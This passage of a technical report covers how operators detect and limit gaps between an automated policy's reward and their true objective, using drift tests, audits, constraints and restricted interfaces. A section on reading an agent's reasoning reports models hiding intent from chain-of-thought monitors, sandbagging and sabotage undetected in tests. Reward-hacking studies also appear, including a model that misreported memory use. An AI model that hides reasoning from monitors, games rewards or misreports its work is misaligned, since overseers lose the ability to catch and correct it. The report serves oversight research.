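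| How the selector averages | Days to switch after B's fall | Typical error in the estimate | Days on which B wrongly looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 300 days | About 600 | 0.17 | Almost none |
| Newest day weighted 0.01 | 110 | 0.21 | Almost none |
| Newest day weighted 0.1 | 11 | 0.69 | 7% |
| Newest day weighted 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 28% |

A selector that reacts to every error in its estimates switches back and forth between policies. It may also get stuck. If it underestimates a policy and stops running it, it gets no new readings for that policy, so the estimate stays too low until the selector tries the policy again.

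Switching can also disturb the service. *ViBE* (2026) studies how to place the parts of large language models on hardware. A placement tuned on one dataset met fewer of its response-time targets on another. Recalibrating recovered most of the loss, but each rearrangement briefly delayed users' requests.

Constant updating has similar drawbacks in lending. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested credit-risk models on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Retraining only when signs of change passed set thresholds cut the cost of updating by about 73% compared with retraining every year. It also kept performance steadier, but modestly reduced the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. Rahman and Tabassum derived the thresholds from the same years on which they tested the rule, so some of the advantage may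 come from hindsight.

### When the reward hides the fall

Suppose that after day 300, new software causes three extra failures that are not logged. B still frees 16 machines and has two logged failures, so its reward stays at 16 − 4 = 12, but its true value, which counts all five failures, falls to 16 − 10 = 6.

No rule for weighting past rewards will ever switch to A. If the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the estimate for B is

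12 × w₁ + 12 × w₂ + … = 12

whichever weights the selector uses. Running A more often does not help either, because it only confirms that A earns 8. The selector's regret is zero, since B really does have the highest reward. The operator loses 2 a day by not running A, and the loss has no natural end. To discover it, the operator needs a measurement from outside the reward, such as an audit.

Fast forgetting can do harm when the measurements are wrong. Suppose the selector can score every policy on each day's records, and the update that hides six of C's failures arrives on day 300. C's measured reward rises from 4 to 16, while B's stays at 12. The plain average takes about 600 days to prefer C, but the average with a weight of 0.1 takes 11, reacting as quickly to this false change as it did to a real one. The operator then loses 8 a day. How fast a selector should forget therefore depends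 partly on how much the operator trusts the newest measurements.

### Selectors built for changing rewards

UCB1, which adds an allowance for uncertainty to each policy's average reward, treats old and new readings alike. Researchers have adapted it to changing rewards in three main ways:

- A sliding window uses only the most recent rounds to compute the averages and allowances.
- Discounting multiplies each past reward by a factor that shrinks with age.
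- Restarts discard everything the selector has learned and begin again.

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes the trade-off behind all three. A selector that keeps few observations has noisy estimates, but keeping many risks bias from conditions that no longer hold.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated 10,000 rounds with three options. The first two had constant success rates of 50% and 30%. The third had a success rate of 40%, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 90%. UCB1 reacted quickly to the improvement because it had seldom tried the third option, so its allowance for that option was still large, but it was very slow to go back to the first option after round 5,000. If it had run the third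 option in all 2,000 good rounds, the plain average of that option's results would have taken another 2,000 × 0.4/0.1 = 8,000 rounds to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 remained. The windowed and discounted versions adapted much faster.

Those versions did well partly because Garivier and Moulines set the window and the discount using the length of the run and the number of changes. In their analysis, a window of τ rounds loses reward in two ways. A short window forces the selector to keep retesting poor options, and a long one keeps out-of-date readings for up to τ rounds after each change. For rewards between 0 and 1, they balance the two with

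τ = 2 × √(T × ln T / number of changes)

where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds this gives a window of about 430 rounds if there are two changes and about 86 if there are fifty. An operator rarely knows the number in advance. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, the guarantee allows a loss per round that never shrinks to zero, however long the selector runs.

Besbes and colleagues count the total size of the changes instead. In each round they take the largest change in any option's average reward, and they require these to add up to no more than a variation budget V. If the packing rewards are divided by 20, as in the UCB1 example, B's fall from 12 to 6 uses 0.3 of the budget. With K options, the smallest regret that any selector can guarantee grows in proportion to

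(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For a fixed V, eight times as many rounds therefore produce four times the regret, so the regret per round halves. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the selector's average reward stays below the best available.

Restarts come close to this limit if they happen at the right intervals. One schedule, from *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021), restarts every K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. For three policies (K) and 10,000 rounds (T), that is about every 670 rounds when V is 1 and every 170 when V is 8. The operator again needs to know V, which measures how much the rewards will change. Both analyses also assume that rewards change in the same way whichever policy runs, so they do not cover a policy whose actions alter its later rewards.

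*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows that a selector can lose a lot of reward after a single change because its old observations delay its response. One common selector runs the option with the best average but explores at random a fixed share of the time. In the paper's example, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 for the first half of the run and 1 afterwards. The second option's average passes 0.5 only after the selector has collected more ones than zeros from it. Exploring more often does not fix this, because the selector also collects more zeros before the change. Whatever the share, this selector's worst-case regret is at least an eighth of the number of rounds.

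Mendelson and Tadmor also prove that, with at most one change, a sliding window's worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), whatever the window. Another method, EXP3.S, achieves roughly √T. The difference may not matter in a short run, since with two options and 10,000 rounds the theorem's lower bound on the sliding window's worst-case regret is only about 61. In Garivier and Moulines' simulations, the sliding window did better than EXP3.S.

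A selector that needed no advance knowledge of the changes would be more practical. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) introduced such a method, MASTER, and proved that its regret grows at the best possible rate. MASTER runs copies of a learning algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts when either of two tests indicates a change. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that neither test can trigger unless the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 39 years at one decision per second. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves like a method that restarts at random. In the 2024 paper's simulations of sudden changes, methods that used statistical change detection to decide when to restart were more reliable.

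### Drift in learned network controllers

Mobile networks are a good place to look for drift because their traffic changes constantly and researchers increasingly propose reinforcement-learning agents to control them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini define drift as an unintended shift in an agent's learned policy or value function (its estimate of future reward) that worsens performance after deployment.

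Researchers simulated an agent that divides radio capacity among three network slices, one each for urgent low-delay messages, large numbers of connected devices, and mobile broadband. The reward weighted meeting service targets at 0.6 and efficient use of capacity at 0.3, and subtracted a delay penalty weighted at 0.1. The researchers trained agents with three methods, then changed the environment suddenly and permanently and tested whether detectors picked up the change.

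The team's own detector, the Composite Drift Index, averages three signals: how far performance measures such as throughput and delay have moved from their values late in training, how much the agent's situations and actions have changed, and how uncertain its neural network has become. They compared it with three existing approaches. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of the drift that the detector caught.

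| What the detector watches | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Drift Index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Unfamiliar situations | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Changes in the environment | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Reward | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

The detector that watched only the reward caught most of the drift, but about 43% of its alarms were false, so an operator who retrained the agent after every alarm would often do so unnecessarily. Ameur and colleagues report that accuracy improved by up to 23.4% over earlier methods. That doesn't match these figures, in which the index is 20.8 percentage points, or about 30%, more accurate than the reward-based detector.

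The experiment covers only part of the definition, because the team changed the environment around trained agents and so tested drift in the workload, not in the policy of an agent that keeps learning. The reward-based detector's high recall also suggests that the change was largely visible in the reward, which leaves untested the harder case where it isn't. The design includes retraining and a simple fallback rule after an alarm, but the team evaluated only detection.

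Other work addresses when to retrain. *ADORN* (2026) trains an agent to weigh lost performance against the number of retrainings in Open RAN, a design that lets operators combine radio equipment from different suppliers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey published in August, finds only limited end-to-end evidence for continually adapting these controllers after deployment.

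## What must be monitored to notice that reward and objective have parted?

When new software causes failures that the log omits, policy B's reward stays at 12, so an alarm based on the reward never goes off. The operator needs at least one measurement of true value that is independent of the reward.

Monitoring the inputs as well does not solve this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) studies systems that assess risks before outcomes are known. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from them, even if the outcomes change. In the paper's tests, such a change moved none of the monitored quantities in either of the two fields studied.

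Measuring the true value of every decision is usually impractical, so operators can monitor easily measured signals continuously and audit the true value of a sample of decisions. The signals reveal many faults sooner than an audit would.

### Changes in the inputs and outputs

The easiest signals to monitor are numbers the system already records, such as arriving jobs, processor use and the limits a policy sets. Three statistical tests check these numbers for different kinds of change.

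The Page-Hinkley test looks for a lasting shift in the average. It keeps a running total:

total = Σ (reading − usual average − tolerance)

The test adds up how far each reading exceeds the usual average, less a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when this total climbs more than a set threshold above its lowest point so far. With a usual average of 0.45, a tolerance of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.5, a rise in processor use to 0.55 adds 0.08 per reading and triggers the alarm at the seventh. A rise to only 0.46 is within the tolerance and triggers no alarm. A second copy of the test with the signs reversed detects falls.

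The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares all the readings from two periods. For each value, it finds the share of readings at or below that value in each period, and its statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. If processor use normally stays between 0.4 and 0.5 and then starts alternating between 0 and 0.9, its average is still 0.45, and the Page-Hinkley total never climbs by more than 0.43. But the share of readings at or below 0.3 rises from zero to half, so D is 0.5.

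The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of readings is. For two quantities that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of r, the squared distance is

(a² + b² − 2rab)/(1 − r²)

If processor and memory use have a correlation of 0.9, a moment when both are 2 standard deviations high scores 4.2, while a moment when one is 2 standard deviations high and the other 2 low scores 80. If the readings follow a bell curve, only 1% of ordinary moments score above 9.2, so a test with that cutoff flags the second case even though neither reading is extreme by itself.

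Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, raise an alarm only when all three tests agree. They chose this rule because a false alarm can trigger needless retraining, while a short delay does little harm. They tried it on seven programs behind an automated parking service, recording processor and memory use every second. The alarm came about ten minutes after they installed a real software update.

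| Test | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley statistic | 4.47 | 7.33 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov D (threshold 0.15) | 0.148 | 0.223 |
| Share of readings with an outlying Mahalanobis distance | 41% | 60% |

Weiß and colleagues report that all three tests passed their thresholds, but the last row does not meet the rule they describe. The rule requires the share of outliers to double and to rise by 0.5, but it rose only from 41% to 60%. The starting share is also strangely high, because the cut-off should flag about 1% of ordinary readings.

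Requiring several tests to agree reduces false alarms but misses more changes. If three independent tests each gave a false alarm on 10% of quiet days and each caught 80% of real changes, all three would agree on 0.1% of quiet days and 51% of changes. Tests that use the same data are not independent, so both figures would be higher in practice. A single update is not enough to estimate either rate. A fuller evaluation would report how often the alarm sounds on healthy data and how long it takes to sound after a change, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. That study also counts each of its ten trained policies as a single observation, because all the runs of one policy share its behaviour.

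Weiß and colleagues run the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on consecutive periods, so a policy that packs slightly tighter every week could keep D below 0.15 for years. Comparing each period with a fixed early one would show the accumulated change.

All these tests detect change, whether or not it does harm. The parking update lowered the accuracy of the team's own fault-finding program, but an update that improved the service could have set off the same alarm. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) notes that detectors that don't use outcomes are prone to false alarms because they have trouble telling noise from an actual change. They also miss harm that doesn't change the inputs, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in how inputs lead to outcomes real drift, and a change in the inputs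 virtual drift.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

An operator can also compare a policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy whose true value people have already checked. Pan and colleagues turned this into a test in 2022, after finding that true value could drop suddenly as agents became more capable. They trained 74 policies of different sizes in their traffic and epidemic simulators. One researcher used true value to label the policies acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must score how likely the unknown one is to be problematic without seeing its true value.

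Their baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in that situation. They measure the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the probabilities match and 1 when the policies have no action in common, or with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They then take either the average distance over the run or the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

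The average and the range of a policy's distance from the trusted policy detect different behaviour. A policy that copies the trusted one for 99 of 100 steps and does something completely different at the other has an average distance of 0.01 and a range of 1. A policy that differs by 0.2 at every step has an average of 0.2 and a range of 0.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

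| Reward the policies trained on | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, average speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
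| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and an operator could not tell which detector is best for a task without the labels. The scores are also rough. The first row has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs, so reordering one pair moves the score by about 5 points.

Distance between actions is a limited guide even when measured perfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure of this kind can guarantee a minimum true value, because small differences in each action can lead to very different situations, as with their insulin patients. A monitor should therefore also compare how much time each policy spends in each situation.

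That comparison is limited because a good new policy may be as far from the reference as a harmful one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested in four small simulated worlds whether any penalty on distance would rank a policy trained on true value above both a safe old policy and one that exploited the reward. In many cases none did. For example, suppose the old policy earns a reward of 5 at distance 0, the good new one 7 at distance 3, and the exploit 12 at distance 4. The good policy beats the old one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 0.67, but beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 5. A monitor with a single distance threshold has a similar problem, because a threshold strict enough to stop the exploit may also stop the improvement.

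Detectors have improved since 2022, mostly by looking for particular kinds of exploit. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combined several specialised detectors and reached an F1 score of 80% (a measure that combines precision and recall), about 10 to 15 points above general anomaly detectors.

Language models can also read records of what another model did. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 5,021 records, each containing a task and a reply, and asked how likely it was that the reply had satisfied the scoring without doing the task. With no special training, the best model reached an AUROC of 96.2%. But among the models that judged every record, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections of long tool-using records, which most resemble an agent's work. Those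 collections also differ from the others in length, type of exploit and method of labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

The lowest false-alarm rate was 2.2%, which still matters when exploits are rare. If 10 replies in 1,000 are exploits and the detector catches nine of them, it also flags about 22 of the other replies, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct.

Operators also need to know when an exploit began so they can decide which past rewards to distrust. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), general-purpose coding agents often noticed that a training run contained reward hacking but dated its start too early or too late. A purpose-built detector dated the start more accurately.

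### How many audits an operator needs

The operator looks for a gap by subtracting the audited value from the reward for the same days. This removes anything that affects both numbers equally, such as a quiet workload. The difference still varies, with a standard deviation of 6 per audited day in the example below.

If the reward is right on average, the mean gap over n audited days has a standard deviation of 6/√n. It exceeds 1.645 × 6/√n only 5% of the time, so the operator sets the alarm there. A real gap of size g will exceed that line 90% of the time if g lies at least 1.282 × 6/√n above it. Solving for n gives

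n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 6/g)²

| Gap per day | What it means in the packing example | Audited days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One unlogged failure | 78 |
| 4 | Two, which cancel B's lead over A | 20 |
| 6 | Three, as for B after the new software | 9 |
| 12 | Six, as for policy C | 3 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many days. The formula also assumes the operator already knows the standard deviation. Three days are too few to estimate it, so an operator who needs to estimate it should add a day or two.

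Few operators need to find every gap. If A's reward is accurate, B remains the better choice until B's gap passes 4, so a 20-day audit is enough to protect that decision. A clean result from a smaller audit is weak evidence against small gaps, since nine audited days would detect a gap of 2 only 26% of the time.

How often the operator audits determines how long a fault lasts. Because of B's hidden failures, the operator loses 2 a day by running B instead of A. Auditing one day in ten takes about 90 days to complete the nine audits needed, for a loss of 180. Auditing every second day takes 18 days and loses 36, but it requires five times as many audits while nothing is wrong.

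The count assumes independent readings, but readings from the same day share a workload and software, so they are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, m readings are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 24 hourly audits with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

### Drawing the sample

Operators should choose the hours to audit at random, because auditing only at convenient times can miss failures. If unlogged failures happen during nightly backups, afternoon audits will never find them. When every hour has the same chance of selection, the sample average is an unbiased estimate for the whole period. Operators should also keep the selection secret until each hour has passed, so that neither the staff nor a learning policy can treat audited hours differently.

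Days need not all have the same chance of being audited. An operator might audit half of the days on which a cheap test raised an alarm and a tenth of the rest. If, say, 10 of 100 days had an alarm and a gap of 11, and the other 90 had a gap of 1, the true average is 2. The sample contains 5 alarm days and 9 others, and its plain average is 4.6. Weighting each day by one over its chance of selection gives the true average, (5 × 2 × 11 + 9 × 10 × 1)/100 = 2. Inverse propensity weighting corrects in the same way for how often an old policy chose each action.

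*Request-and-Reverify* is designed for cases where true outcomes are expensive to measure. A first test flags a possible problem, and a second one checks it. This saves money, but the first test would never flag B's hidden failures, so some audits have to happen even when nothing looks wrong.

Auditors also have to score by the operator's current objective. Failures become more serious once the cluster hosts payment services, and auditors who still subtract 2 per failure would find no gap between reward and objective.

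### Keeping the audit out of the reward

If the audited value is added to the reward, the audit is no longer an independent check on the selector's choice. The audited value is the better measurement, but it is subject to the winner's curse once the selector uses it to choose. With ten equally good policies, each audited for nine days, and a standard deviation of 6 in the daily audited value, the winner's audited average will be about 3 too high.

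Training makes the problem worse because it can change a policy until it scores well on the measurement. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words but ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer. Its replies grew until they reached the length limit, which may have cut off the final line, where the answer belonged.

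They had also built a score to warn of such behaviour, but it used the same three features as the reward and depended mostly on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and became almost the same for every reply, so it could no longer separate good replies from bad. They conclude that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the reward it monitors.

Sahoo and Shenk also recommend adding correctness to the reward, which would have made this reward much better. An operator who adds correctness, or who repairs a log after an audit, needs new audit data from another source to check the repaired reward.

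### Following the gap over time

Operators can use audits continuously by recomputing the correlation between reward and audited value over the most recent readings as new ones arrive. Sahoo and Shenk did this afterwards with the records of their training run. The reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the rolling correlation stayed near 0 and ended at −0.02. They had the correct answer for each of about 15,000 replies. With only ten audited days, an operator could easily see a correlation of up to 0.63 between unrelated numbers.

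A high correlation between reward and true value doesn't prove safety either. If three failures go unlogged every day, the correlation is exactly 1 despite the gap of 6 between them. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, the correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for the same agents early in training, but still high.

The size of the gap therefore needs its own trend. Sahoo and Shenk track a quantity they call the Regret Gap, which is unrelated to a selector's regret:

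gap = (rise in reward since the start) − α × (rise in true value since the start)

Here α converts true value to the scale of the reward. In the packing example α is 1, so B's hidden failures give a gap of 0 − (−6) = 6, and replacing B with C gives 4 − (−8) = 12. In their experiment the gap ended at about 1.1. They estimate α from the first tenth of training, assuming the two measures move together then. If they do not, α is near zero and the gap is just the rise in reward, so every rise in reward would count as a warning.

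A long-term holdout group can reveal slow effects that a short trial misses, such as users leaving after months of delays. The operator keeps a small random share of machines or users on the reference policy for months and compares them with the rest. Both groups have the same season, workload and software, so a lasting difference comes from the policies.

Keeping 5% of machines on A as a holdout initially gives up 5% of B's lead of 4, or 0.2 a day. After the new software arrives, an audit of the two groups would show true values of 8 for A and 6 for B, while their rewards would still be 8 and 12. Comparing the groups by reward would therefore still favor B, the wrong choice. The comparison also misses any harm that reaches both groups, such as congestion on a shared network.

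### Checking often without false alarms

Each time an operator tests a trend, there is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong, 20 independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Weekly tests reach that number in under five months. The risk rises more slowly when the tests are repeated on one growing dataset, because the data overlap. But 20 evenly spaced, ordinary two-sided tests at the same level still give a false alarm about a quarter of the time, and more tests raise the risk further.

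One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned looks, so that each of the 20 uses a 0.25% test. Detecting a gap of 2 at any one look then takes 151 audited days instead of 78, and the operator has to set the number of looks in advance.

A confidence sequence removes that restriction. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true average 95% of the time at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each day, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average on every day at once. The operator can look as often as they like and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero. For independent readings with bell-curve errors and a standard deviation of 6, one such sequence is

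average gap ± 6 × √[2(1 + cn)/(cn²) × ln(√(1 + cn)/0.05)]

where n is the number of audited days and c is a constant that the operator fixes at the start, which determines when the interval is relatively tightest. The table uses c = 0.1.

| Audited days | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 3.7 | ± 6.9 |
| 30 | ± 2.1 | ± 3.4 |
| 100 | ± 1.2 | ± 1.8 |
| 300 | ± 0.7 | ± 1.1 |

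The intervals are wider because they allow unlimited looks at the data. If a gap of 6 is present from the start, the sequence typically excludes zero by about day 13.

Old data slow a confidence sequence's response to a change, as they slow a selector that averages all its history. If the gap appears after 300 clean audited days, the average needs about 60 more days to move far enough to raise an alarm. The operator can start a new sequence after each software update, but each one has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. A Page-Hinkley test on the audited gap can also detect a late change, and its threshold determines how often it gives a false alarm.

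### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and operators can monitor it for signs of reward hacking. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had one model read the reasoning of a stronger one during coding tasks. This could be far more effective at finding reward hacking than watching only actions and outputs. But according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising suspicious thoughts during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. The monitor was no longer an independent check because it had become part of the reward.

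In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how well chain-of-thought monitoring holds up as models get more training and more time to reason. By September 2026, the method was less reliable for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, than for earlier models. The Astra system card describes a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

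OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that do not depend on their stated reasoning. It reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Most of the evidence comes from such tests, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new, looped design. The experts it quoted worried mainly that other companies would take the design further, and not necessarily that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to read.

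### Which signal shows which failure

| Failure | Signal that shows it | Signal that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The workload changes and the policy earns less | Reward; tests on the inputs | Comparison of actions with the trusted policy, if both still act alike |
| New software causes failures that the log omits | Audited gap between reward and true value | Reward; tests on the inputs; correlation of reward with true value |
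| An update hides failures that the log used to record | Audit; a sudden drop in logged failures | Reward, which rises as if the service had improved |
| A new policy exploits a gap in the measurements | Audit; often a comparison with the trusted policy | Reward |
| A learning policy changes a little every week | Comparison with a fixed reference policy | Tests that compare one week with the next |
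| The operator's objective changes | Audit scored by the new objective | Reward; any audit scored by the old objective |
| Users leave slowly because of the policy | Long-term holdout group with audited outcomes | Short trials |
| A language-model agent conceals an exploit | Audit of the finished work | Its stated reasoning |

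## What keeps the selection close to the operator's objective?

An operator who relies on audits discovers a harmful policy only after it has run. Safeguards can act earlier, by restricting which policies the selector may choose, what those policies can do and when they go live, or by changing the reward. Each safeguard needs some information about the objective that the reward lacks, so one that uses the same faulty measurements as the reward gives little protection.

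### Limits on the choice

The packing reward lets savings make up for failures, so a policy that frees enough machines can be selected despite its failures. An operator can prevent this with a constraint, a limit that a policy must meet before its reward counts, such as at most three failures.

| Policy | Reward | Logged failures | Audited failures | Meets a cap of 3 on logged failures | Meets a cap of 3 on audited failures |
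|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 12 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 16 | 3 | 9 | Yes | No |

The selector still runs C under the cap on logged failures, because that cap uses the same incomplete log as the reward. The cap on audited failures rules out C, so the selector runs B, even though the reward is as inaccurate as before.

A short audit can misjudge a policy that is close to the cap. If failures happen independently at random, B would exceed the cap on 14% of days, and C would stay within it on 2%. Over nine audited days, B's average would exceed the cap less than 2% of the time, and C's would almost never stay within it.

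An operator can check every policy on a short list this way, but not every policy that training passes through. Training methods therefore often turn the constraint into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, that the policy pays for each unit of the limited quantity. The price changes after each round:

new price = max(0, old price + β × (measured amount − limit))

Here β sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it. The operator chooses the limit, and the method finds the weight that enforces it.

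In the packing example, suppose the penalty per audited failure starts at 0 and changes by β = 0.1 for each failure over or under the cap. C runs first and exceeds the cap by 6, so the penalty rises to 0.6. B now scores 12 − 0.6 × 2 = 10.8 and C scores 16 − 0.6 × 9 = 10.6, so B runs. B is one failure under the cap, so the penalty falls to 0.5 and C runs again, scoring 11.5 to B's 11. The penalty then rises to 1.1, and B runs for six rounds until the penalty is back to 0.5.

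From then on, the selector runs C in one round out of seven and B in the other six. Failures average (6 × 2 + 9)/7 = 3, which meets the cap, but the average true value is 10.9, compared with 12 for running B every time. The penalty on failures enforces the cap only on average, so an operator who wants every policy to stay within the cap has to remove the ones that don't.

*Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) enforces if-then rules by penalizing violations. Its agent delivers supplies by moving around a map, and the amount each region receives depends on how long the agent spends there. One kind of rule requires that if some regions get more than a threshold, others get at least a minimum.

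An agent can satisfy an if-then rule by keeping the condition false or by meeting the requirement. The method scores how hard each option seems and picks one at random to enforce, favouring the one with the lower score. With scores of 1 and 3, it picks the option that seems easier 75% of the time. It sometimes picks the other because the option that seems easier may turn out to be impossible.

The simulations covered deliveries of medical supplies in Beijing during the Covid-19 pandemic and pesticide spraying on farmland in Canada. The reward is negative because it penalizes resource use. The table compares results, averaged over ten runs, for an agent trained without constraints and one trained on the priced reward.

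| Task | Violation, no constraints | Violation, with prices | Reward, no constraints | Reward, with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, one if-then rule | 4.8 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −13.1 |
| Medical, enough for each region or else equal shares | 30.2 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −18.5 |
| Medical, enough and equal shares together | 54.0 | 37.2 | −2.1 | −9.6 |
| Farm, one if-then rule | 4.9 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −45.4 |
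| Farm, enough for each region or else equal shares | 10.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −9.5 |
| Farm, enough and equal shares together | 19.5 | 4.3 | −2.1 | −24.5 |

The penalties removed almost all violations except where the agent had to meet both requirements at once, which may be impossible. The reward became 4 to 22 times more negative, but much of this is not a real loss to the operator, because the reward counts only the resources used and the unconstrained agent scored well by delivering too little. Under an older penalty method that could only approximate the if-then rules, the agent broke them at least as badly as the unconstrained agent on all three medical tasks, so a penalty works only if it applies to the quantity the operator means to limit.

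### Limits on what a policy can do

A cap on failures does not stop a program from misreporting its memory use, as some of the cache policies that a language model wrote did. Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan to leave the model only a small part of the work. Developers write the code that decides when a policy runs, collects the data and carries out the decision. The model writes a function that stores nothing between calls, in one of two forms:

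- A VALUE function turns the current state into a single number, such as how many copies of a service to run.
- A RANK function scores every item, such as each object in a cache, and the developers' code acts on the resulting order.

When the function needs history, it uses ready-made components called listeners, which keep figures like moving averages and percentiles. Developers check each listener once and can then reuse it. A cache policy written this way keeps no data about the cached objects, so it has no memory use to misreport. The form can also block other exploits, since a program that only ranks transactions, for instance, can't raise its score by leaving most of them out.

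The model writes its function in Anvil, a restricted language based on C++. Anvil has no pointers or arrays, so a program can't read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. It has no memory allocation, so memory use can't keep growing. It also has no recursion or unlimited loops, so every program finishes. These guarantees hold for every valid Anvil program, as long as the listeners it calls are also safe.

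Dwivedula and colleagues tested Vulcan on scheduling jobs on discounted spot machines. They measured how much each policy saved compared with a simple rule that uses spot machines whenever it can. After 100 rounds of search, Vulcan's policy saved nearly 4.9 times as much as the best published rule and 1.7 times as much as the policy from an unrestricted search with the same number of rounds. The search took 2.5 hours and cost $11.

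The winning function used listeners to tell whether spot machines had recently been scarce or plentiful, and it saved about 2.6 times as much as the best policy found without listeners. The scores came from a simulator. The search used 5% of the 21,600 test cases, and the rest are probably similar, because all the cases pair different jobs with recorded availability for the same four machine types.

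An interface can also be too narrow. In one cache experiment, a standard rule picked eight objects, and the model's function chose which of them to remove. In one version the rule was FIFO (first in, first out), and in another it was LRU, which removes the object that has gone longest without a request.

| Policy | Improvement over FIFO |
|---|---|
| LRU, written by people | 0.04% to 7.53% |
| Model chooses among LRU's eight | 0.05% to 7.76% |
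| Model chooses among FIFO's eight | 0.01% to 0.19% |
| Unrestricted search, after people fixed its faults | 1.2% to 13.66% |

None of the narrow versions had a safety fault, but they hardly improved on the rules they started from. Vulcan is designed to fall between these extremes.

Anvil guarantees that a program runs safely, but the program can still produce results the operator doesn't want. For example, Policy C could be a valid VALUE function that returns how tightly to pack a machine. Developers can limit the outputs, as Dwivedula and colleagues did by allowing only three actions in the spot-machine task. But to limit tightness, developers would have to know where packing becomes dangerous.

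### Checking a policy before it runs

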